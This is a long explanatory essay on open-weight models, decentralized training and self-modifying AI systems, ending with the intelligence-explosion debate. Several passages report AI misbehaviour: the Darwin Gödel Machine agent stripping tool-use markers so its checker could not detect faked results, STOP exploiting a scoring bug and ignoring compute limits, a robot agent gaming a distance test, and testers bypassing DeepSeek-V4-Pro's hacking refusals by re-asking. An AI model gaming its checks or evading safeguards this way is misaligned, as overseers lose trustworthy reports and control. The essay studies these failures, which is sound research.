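The most immediate benefit of open models is more competition, though closed companies already compete with one another. Anyone may host an open model, so no single seller can raise its price very far. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at DeepSeek's own prices. A customer whose task an open model can already do has little need for a better one, even if Lambert is right that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and open ones are always catching up.

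Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, and AISI does some of its own safety research this way. This may not make the published model safer, because its developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The research mostly benefits later models, and it is more useful when researchers also have the training data, as they do with OLMo.

The strongest argument for open models is that if only a few companies can run the best AI, they decide who may use it and on what terms. With an open model, a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and a government can rely on a system that no foreign company can alter or withdraw.

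Open weights don't spread this power evenly, though. Even at four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up about 800 gigabytes, roughly 25 times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch found in 2025 that those that fit on such a card matched frontier performance within a year. Users still depend on a few companies for new models, unless groups without a data centre can learn to train them together over the internet.

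### Arguments against open release

The main objection to releasing a model openly is that nobody can undo the release, whereas the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. Supporters of openness can reply that closed models usually reach the same level first, which gives everyone some warning. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. That time is useful only to people who have access to the best closed models and act on what they find.

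Open models also have weaker safeguards. A closed developer can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users, while an open one mostly has to rely on training the model to refuse, which other people can often undo. When AISI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again, without undoing the training. A developer could instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining text, which is harder to reverse. This might work for some biological knowledge but is much less promising for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

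There is already evidence that open models can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A closed model might be able to do the same, but its developer would have a chance of noticing.

Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

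Both arguments depend on what the model can do. The benefits of openness probably outweigh the risks if a model adds little to an attacker's abilities, but a few months' warning may be too short if it can break into well-defended networks unaided. Governments could therefore test models before release and ask developers to hold back the weights of the most dangerous ones. This would have little effect unless it included Chinese developers. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly didn't cover open models.

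## Training over the internet instead of in one data centre

The volunteers who built BLOOM trained it on a public supercomputer. If volunteers could pool their own chips over the internet, an open community might train a frontier model without a large laboratory, and open models would depend less on a few companies. Several start-ups have trained language models this way since 2024. The best of these models now match data-centre models from 2023, but the largest runs used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model.

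### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A large training run usually splits each batch of text among many machines, each with its own copy of the model. Every machine works out a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on its share of the text. At every step, the machines average their gradients and all make the same adjustment. None can start the next step until the averaging is finished.

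Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and each machine sends two bytes per parameter. That makes 20 gigabytes, which takes 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) to upload at 100 Mbit/s. If each step takes ten seconds to compute and the machines exchange results after every step, the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting. If the machines exchange results only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds and then upload for 1,600, so the chips are busy about three-quarters of the time. Sending one byte per parameter instead of two raises this to 86%.

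Servers in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes a second. *Decentralized Training Looms*, in which the start-up Pluralis argues for training over the internet, puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections with ordinary methods would take 5,000 years.

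Ordinary training also works badly when machines drop out, because one missing machine holds up all the others. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but volunteers may leave every few minutes.

### DiLoCo

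Most training over the internet builds on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, give each site a copy of the same model and its own share of the text. A site can be a whole cluster of chips with fast links between them. It trains its copy alone for, say, 500 steps, then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends only the difference. A second training procedure, the outer optimiser, averages these differences and updates the shared model:

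Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ)

m ← μm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + μm)

Here k is the number of sites, θ is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round, and θᵢ is site i's parameters at the end of it. The momentum, m, is a fading record of earlier rounds, μ sets how slowly it fades, and α is the step size. Every site then replaces its copy with the new θ and starts the next round.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and three sites move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The average difference is 0.06, so with α at 1 and no momentum, the new value is 0.94, the average of the three sites' values. If earlier rounds also lowered this parameter, momentum lowers it a little further.

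Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, meaning it was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary training with the same amount of text and computation reached a slightly worse 15.30 and used 500 times as much communication. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse.

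The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, and later measurements are less favourable. According to Epoch AI, training at eight sites instead of one lowers a model's quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to match its quality.

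### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

The first well-known model trained this way was INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training its 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using chips from 30 providers and up to 14 servers at once across three continents. Each server trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, then spent one to seven minutes exchanging results. Exchanging results only every 100 steps, and sending one byte per parameter instead of the usual four, cut communication 400-fold. The chips were computing 83% of the time when the servers were spread across continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

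Nous Research, another start-up, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on its own network, Psyche. The training method exchanges updates at every step but sends only the most important parts of each.

Covenant AI combined both kinds of saving in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 parameters, using two bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This shrank an update from 288 gigabytes to about two. Participants added whatever they left out to their next update, so small changes in a consistent direction would add up until they were large enough to send.

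Exchanging updates took 70 seconds on average, which left the chips computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say they limited each node's download speed to 500 Mbit/s, but at that speed, fetching the other 19 participants' updates would take about ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip, in which case the participants had far faster connections than most homes do.

Lidin and colleagues also compared the models with some that other developers had trained in data centres, using MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either.

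| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7% | 70.3% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2% | 63.7% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In a data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 41.7% | 76.2% |
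| LLM360 K2 | In a data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5% | 82.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In a data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6% | 84.3% |

An early version of Consilience, which Nous was still developing, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Covenant-72B did much better, roughly matching LLaMA-2-70B with a little over half the training computation. This suggests that slow connections needn't ruin a model of this size. But Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and the last part of Covenant's training used a better mixture of text that included instructions, code and mathematics, so the comparison can't show how much the slow connections reduced quality.

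Covenant may not be the largest model trained over the internet. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, said in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025 and was now retraining it in public. Size alone is a poor measure of a model's quality, as Consilience shows.

### Splitting one model among many graphics cards

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory to train the whole model. Anyone could join Covenant, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which rules out nearly all hobbyists.

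Pluralis instead splits the model into stages of a few layers each. Each machine runs one stage on a piece of text and passes the result to a machine that holds the next stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that this method needs less communication relative to computation as models grow. If the layers become twice as wide, each machine has twice as much to send but about four times as much to compute.

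The messages are still too large for a home connection. In Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, each 671-megabit message would have taken more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s, while the computing took less than a third of a second. Avraham and colleagues therefore designed the network so that each message can be reconstructed exactly from a hundredth of its numbers. Machines that hold the same layers also average 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, in the background, to stop their copies drifting apart.

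The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and covered 500 billion tokens. In all, 330 machines contributed, about 60 at a time, and machines left 607 times without stopping the run. It processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre with the same rated computing power would have. Pluralis also trained the model in a data centre for a little under half as many steps, and the loss over those steps was slightly lower than in the internet run. Both runs used the same compressed design, so the difference excludes any increase in loss caused by the compression itself.

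Most contributors had consumer graphics cards, but half of the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so many were probably servers rather than typical home computers. Pluralis itself ran all the machines for the first and last stages, which made up 30% of the computing power, and some in every other stage.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at problems, and the machines that do this don't need to exchange data with one another. They download the current model, generate attempts and send back the text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes, whereas a gradient for the model would take up many gigabytes. Graphics cards too small to train a model can often still run it.

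Prime Intellect used this division of labour to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The company let anybody generate attempts, while a small group of trusted machines updated the weights (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and generating the attempts took four times as much computation as the training itself.

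The new weights still have to reach every contributor. At two bytes per parameter they total 64 gigabytes, which takes nearly an hour and a half to download at 100 Mbit/s. Relay servers pass on each piece of the file as it arrives. Contributors can keep working during the download because the training can use attempts from a slightly outdated model.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 improved on QwQ-32B, the Alibaba model they started from. A community could do the same with a stronger open-weight model, but it would still depend on a company for the pretraining. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a conventional cluster, presumably because that was easier once it could afford one. The company now has a large business selling computing power and training tools, and raised $130 million in July 2026, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect*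 (2026).

### Checking work from strangers

A network that pays for contributions attracts people who want the money without doing the work. In INTELLECT-2, someone could save money by generating attempts with a smaller model. To prevent this, each machine has to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, taken every 32 tokens. A trusted machine runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the result with the fingerprint. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the text, which has to be done one token at a time, because the checker can process all the tokens at once. The checker can also test just a random sample, since cheats don't know which attempts it will pick. A fixed formula assigns the problems, so nobody can choose only the easy ones.

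Pretraining is harder to check, because repeating a participant's training steps takes as much computation as doing them originally. Covenant's checking program instead measures the model's loss on a small piece of text before and after applying the participant's update. If the update reduces the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the participant probably copied somebody else's work and gets a negative score. The program also scales down unusually large updates so that no one participant can dominate the average.

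This makes laziness unprofitable, but it may not stop sabotage. An update could lower the loss and still teach the model hidden bad behaviour, which a brief test on ordinary text would be unlikely to reveal. Checking also wastes work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each Covenant round, but only 16.9 had theirs counted. The 94.5% figure leaves out this wasted work.

Pluralis relies more on controlling who can join. A central server checks each machine's hardware, connection and software, then issues a credential that expires unless the server renews it. Anyone could apply to join, but Pluralis could exclude them or end the run.

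### How far these runs are from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in frontier runs was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

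The 2026 runs have not kept up with that trend. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, less than twice as many as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B took only 3 × 10²². A 20-fold increase is much easier to achieve when it requires a few more servers than when it requires hundreds of thousands of chips.

Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because developers have yet to combine all the known ways of saving it. The harder problem is finding enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's network cost about $30 billion to build, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷, enough for a frontier model in late 2025. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that networks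 for training over the internet could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

The Bitcoin figure seems optimistic to me as a guide to volunteers, since miners earn money that they can spend at once.

A training network would need a comparable way to pay contributors. Covenant rewards its participants through a blockchain. Pluralis wants contributors to share the income from a model without any of them being able to extract its complete weights, so a community could train a model together without making it open-weight. In the 2026 run, though, Pluralis itself held every part of the model because it had machines in every stage and saved regular copies.

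More participants don't necessarily make a run larger. Only 208 of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join Pluralis-8B got in, mostly because the run was already full. Pluralis chose not to add machines to its slowest stage because extra copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning by more than the added speed would have made up for. A community would also need computing power for experiments, which take up most of a leading laboratory's research budget. Small experiments suit a scattered network because each can run at one site, but tests close to full size have the same problems as the final run.

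Large companies can use these methods too, so better methods for slow connections may help the leading companies as well as volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training from a single company's use of several distant data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single-company run with ten gigawatts of power spread over a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

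These networks could matter to governments even when they are well behind the frontier. Rules for AI training are easiest to enforce when the chips are in a few large, visible buildings with known owners. A network like Covenant's has no such building, so the rules can control, roughly, only models too large for it to train.

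## AI systems that modify themselves

People usually choose a model's design, data and training procedure, but a growing number of research systems do some of this work on themselves. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts this as recursive self-improvement if the system keeps its changes and uses the revised version in the next round. A chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify, because the next conversation starts from the same model.

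Self-improvement is fully recursive only if the revised system is also better at finding the next change. This is harder than keeping useful changes, and few experiments have tested it properly. Most existing systems rewrite their scaffold, which is ordinary code, and do not change the model's weights.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the strictest version in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever its designer knows about the environment. It also has a utility function, a formula for what it should achieve, such as the total reward it can expect in future. A part of the program called the proof searcher works through possible proofs, each paired with code that would carry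 out a rewrite. In simplified form, it looks for a proof that:

U(rewrite now) > U(keep the current code and go on searching)

U is the expected utility. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is the best choice available. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The rewrite may even remove the proof searcher, as he notes in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007).

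Suppose the machine's job is to sort long lists, and the searcher finds a faster method. The axioms cover both the method and the computer, so the searcher might well prove that the new code gives the same result in fewer steps. No similar proof is possible for a coding agent built on a language model, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of weights will react to a new tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that even a useful-sounding tool for running tests may confuse an agent if it suits a different setup. The guarantee of optimality also covers only provable improvements, as *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* acknowledges. The machine rejects a helpful change if it can't prove that the change helps.

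### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The practical alternative is to try a change and measure the result. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions of the program, and returns the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on its own code:

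Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, and L is the language model, which never changes. The scoring function û rates an improver by the solutions it produces on a set of n practice tasks:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

For each task, s is a starting solution and u is the function that scores them. A new improver therefore gets a high score if it is good at improving other programs.

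In the main experiment, the programs had to work out a hidden rule from labelled strings of ten bits. The labels showed whether certain hidden positions contained an odd or even number of ones, and some labels were wrong. Average accuracy on fresh examples rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text in the code, that did little harm to a short practice program but broke the improver.

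Zelikman and colleagues also gave five new kinds of problem to an improver that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds. It beat the original improver on all five, scoring 75.1% against 21.2% on a set of logic problems, but only 22.1% against 20.6% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. So the later improver was better at improving other programs, at least small ones. That doesn't guarantee that it was better at improving itself, since it is a longer and more delicate program.

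### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to a full coding agent. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, at first containing only one, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
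3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents attempt 200 in total.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The archive matters because a poor change can lead to a good one later. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects, and did the same on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part of the method removed:

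| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Much of the improvement came from features that a human engineer might have added. The agent learned to replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best.

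The fourth row is the most informative about recursion. When the starting agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the full gain, so most of the progress required only a fixed improver and a good search method. The other 11 points are evidence that letting the improver change also helps. But luck may account for part of that difference, because a run takes about two weeks and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

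The scores in the table also come from tasks that the system used to choose among agents. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A fairer test is to run each agent on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

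The language model and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed the same throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the finished SWE-bench agent, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold, so the changes didn't help only one model.

### The swap test

Comparing a changing improver with a fixed one still doesn't fully show whether the changing one has become better at improving agents, because after a few rounds the two are working on different agents, and one of those agents may be easier to improve. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any improver would add 10 points to A or 80 to B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times better even though the two improvers are equally good.

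Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a swap test that avoids this. It gives an earlier and a later improver identical copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then scores the results on tasks that neither used. The later improver is better if:

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

Here g(s, I) is the average gain when improver I works on starting system s. STOP's trial on new problems is a small test of this kind.

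Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim a better improver, but only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. The result depended on the language model in one of the four, STOP, and the later improver did better in the other three. The clearest case is MetaRSI, where the original improver added 4.9 points to a system and the updated one added 7.2. MASS, another of the three, is less convincing because a single model acted as agent, judge and optimiser, and the gains disappeared on two benchmarks that score answers by running code.

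A language model did the first round of classification for this census and made many mistakes, but an independent coder rechecked all the comparisons between improvers. The count of four is therefore more reliable than most of the census's other figures. However, it also depends on which tests researchers ran, and the remaining 22 systems might pass if someone tested them.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, applies a similar cycle of mutation and selection to problems that people give it, not to its own code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs and has a language model alter some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user typically supplies, then scores the new programs. Choosing what to score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which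 constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own AI work. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also made FlashAttention, a standard component of many language models, up to 32.5% faster, and optimizing kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. According to Google Cloud, a task-scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

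The company reported these figures itself, but they come from real operations, so they are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and has made Gemini cheaper to train, which creates a feedback loop, but a weak one. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a saving of 1% is about three days' progress. AlphaEvolve's search procedure stayed the same, and cheaper training doesn't by itself make the next Gemini better at proposing changes. The time saved for engineers could matter more, but AlphaEvolve can save it only on problems where a program can score every attempt.

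### Scaffolds and research agents in 2026

Researchers have since changed some of the parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This makes sense because an agent that programs well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let a system edit the procedure that produces its changes. But these edits may make the procedure worse as easily as better. When the Hyperagents researchers moved their improver to new tasks, they also moved the improved task-solving agent, so Chen and colleagues don't count the result as a swap test.

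Other work tries to stop scaffolds from becoming too specialised. RRSI limits how many changes the system may make at once. One component looks for changes that exploit a particular benchmark, and another removes changes that use too many resources for what they add. Huxiu's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that these restraints improved results by up to 4.3 percentage points on benchmarks not used in the search and reduced token use by about 30%.

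ELITE goes further and chooses changes without running the benchmark. It makes several modified copies of an agent, compares their code and merges the compatible ideas. Huxiu reports that ELITE raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long. This is promising if checking changes uses most of the resources, although the researchers still needed the benchmark to check whether ELITE had worked.

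AIDE² is closer to automated AI research. The agent normally runs machine-learning experiments, but here it tries to improve its own program. It edits its code and tests the new version on research tasks, and the results of a hidden evaluation determine whether that version replaces the old one. According to Huxiu, it ran by itself for eight days and found seven successive improvements to its search strategy, memory and handling of long texts. On four sets of tasks not used in the search, including weather prediction, the resulting agent matched or beat a research agent that human engineers had built for production use.

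The AIDE² team then tested recursion directly. They asked both an agent that the system had discovered and the human-built agent to improve a research agent. Each ran three times from the same starting point. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the team called the result inconclusive. AIDE² had become better at research tasks, but this did not measurably make it better at improving research agents.

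### Models that edit their own weights

A scaffold can only make better use of the knowledge already in a model. To go beyond that, a system has to change the model's weights. This is riskier because an edit that improves one skill can damage another, and nobody can tell why by inspecting the edit.

Huxiu describes an experiment called Self-Rewriting, in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its weights directly. It improved for eight rounds in a row and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image benchmark from 7% to 70%. With smaller models, the method had no effect or did harm. The unseen problems are a reasonable outside check on the model's mathematics, but better mathematics doesn't show that the later versions were better at choosing edits. The repair doesn't show that the method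 can add new abilities, since the copy only regained ones that the original already had.

Most systems that change weights do it indirectly, by revising the training data and training again in the usual way. ECG-RSI did this for three rounds. Chen and colleagues report that its average gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores on three of the benchmarks fell. DataFoundry performed best after two rounds, and a third lowered its score on finance tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

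### How a system can game its own test

A self-improving system keeps whatever raises its score, including changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. STOP produced an "accuracy" of over 1000% this way. The scoring code counted how many predictions matched the right answers and divided by the number of answers. One program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, so the code counted more matches than there were answers. STOP also selected programs that ignored the limits on computing, because they scored higher, until the researchers enforced those limits.

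A more instructive case of cheating arose when researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce its faked tool use. Its underlying model, Claude, sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running a tool. To detect this, the researchers inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and their checking program looked for imitated markers in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two changes because it had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The fake results remained, but the checker could no longer find them. The best agent that did not cheat scored 1.67.

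Hiding the checking code from the agent made such cheating less common but evidently didn't prevent it. A stricter rule for accepting changes may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues describe a robot-control system that accepted a new skill only after repeat trials, fresh scenes and a separate held-out task. The system never completed its target task in 123 rounds. Its test for reaching an object accepted any point within a certain distance of the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

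Scores can also rise by chance, without any cheating. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes any real difference, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the scores vary independently by chance, it will accept about four changes on average, and its best score will exceed the starting score by about 2.5 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is three points, the apparent gain is 7.5 points. The gain disappears when somebody tests the final system on new tasks.

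Several experiments have compared the score that guided a system's changes with an outside test:

| System | Score used to choose or reward changes | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent | Rose from 50.8% to 93.2% | Rose by 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks |
| RRSI without its restraints | 92.8, the highest of any version | 40.3, within a point of the original scaffold |
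| A model trained on its own judgements | Rose from 72% to 94% | Stayed at 20% |

The first system made real progress, though much less than its own score suggested. The last system made no progress. Judges from other model families also accepted many of its wrong answers, so a second AI judge may not be an independent check.

### Lasting gains without proven acceleration

The evidence supports a modest form of self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey that has not been peer reviewed, Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. They do not find that anyone has demonstrated unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

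One swap test can't show whether improvement is accelerating. MetaRSI's updated improver produced almost 50% more gain than the original, but the next improver might add only a little to that, and the one after it nothing. Chen and colleagues would require a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, with the total cost reported. Such a series would be expensive, and nearly three-quarters of the studies in their census ran the improvement loop only once or didn't state how many times they ran it. A small acceleration could therefore exist unnoticed. A large one on a fixed model seems less likely, because a scaffold can correct only some of the model's mistakes.

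## Sudden or gradual: the takeoff debate from Good to today

Most self-modifying systems that researchers have built improve for a few rounds and then slow down or stop. People who expect a sudden takeoff think a system as capable as its designers would keep improving. People were making this argument decades before anyone could build even these limited systems.

### Good's inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow.

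His premises don't establish that. They imply that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. ECG-RSI's gains shrank even faster over its three rounds of retraining. To get an explosion, Good needs a further premise, that a better designer always finds the next step easier, or at least not much harder.

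### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did the most to develop Good's idea. In late 2008 he debated it with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated it again in person in 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Yudkowsky expected the jump to be local as well as abrupt, meaning a single project would pull far ahead of everybody else, perhaps within weeks or hours. Human researchers improve their tools but think with much the same brains as their ancestors. An AI that redesigned its own way of thinking would also improve its ability to redesign itself.

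Hanson expected a takeoff more like the Industrial Revolution. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view with the example of gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway. Different people made these inventions, and each gave others something to build on. If AI also consists of many small innovations, a project that works alone has to reinvent nearly all of them, and one that trades ideas with others can't keep its lead for long.

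Much of the debate depends on whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights, which one team could keep to itself, or from thousands of minor ones. Yudkowsky's main evidence for the first view is that humans can do far more than chimpanzees, although the two species separated only about seven million years ago, too recently for evolution to have added very many new genes.

In 2013, Yudkowsky reframed the question as one of returns on reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also argued against simply projecting past trends forward. The number of transistors on a chip used to double about every 18 months, with engineers who thought at human speed. If they thought a million times faster, a year's thinking would take 31 seconds, and it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took 18 months. It would still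 take more than a minute, because factories and experiments would not speed up with the engineers.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom David Thorstad lists among the idea's leading defenders, put the disagreement into one line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, including the system's own work on itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement requires. In these terms, Good assumed that optimisation power would rise faster than recalcitrance.

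An AI that had just learned to read well would find its next gains easy, because humanity has already written the books, and each gain would make it a better researcher. If its optimisation power doubled while the next improvement became only 50% harder, progress would speed up by a third. An AI that had already eliminated its common mistakes would find further gains harder, because the remaining mistakes would be rare and each would have a different cause. If its optimisation power doubled but the next improvement was four times as hard, progress would slow by half, even though the AI was contributing more than before.

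The formula helps to state the disagreement but can't settle it, because nobody can measure recalcitrance before seeing how much progress a given effort produces. The history of science gives little support to Good's view. Astral Codex Ten cites research finding that discoveries usually come at a constant rate even though the number of researchers grows exponentially. If so, recalcitrance in those fields has risen about as fast as optimisation power. But an AI, unlike human researchers, might get cleverer with each discovery.

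### Chollet's argument from the environment

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet went further and called an intelligence explosion impossible. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

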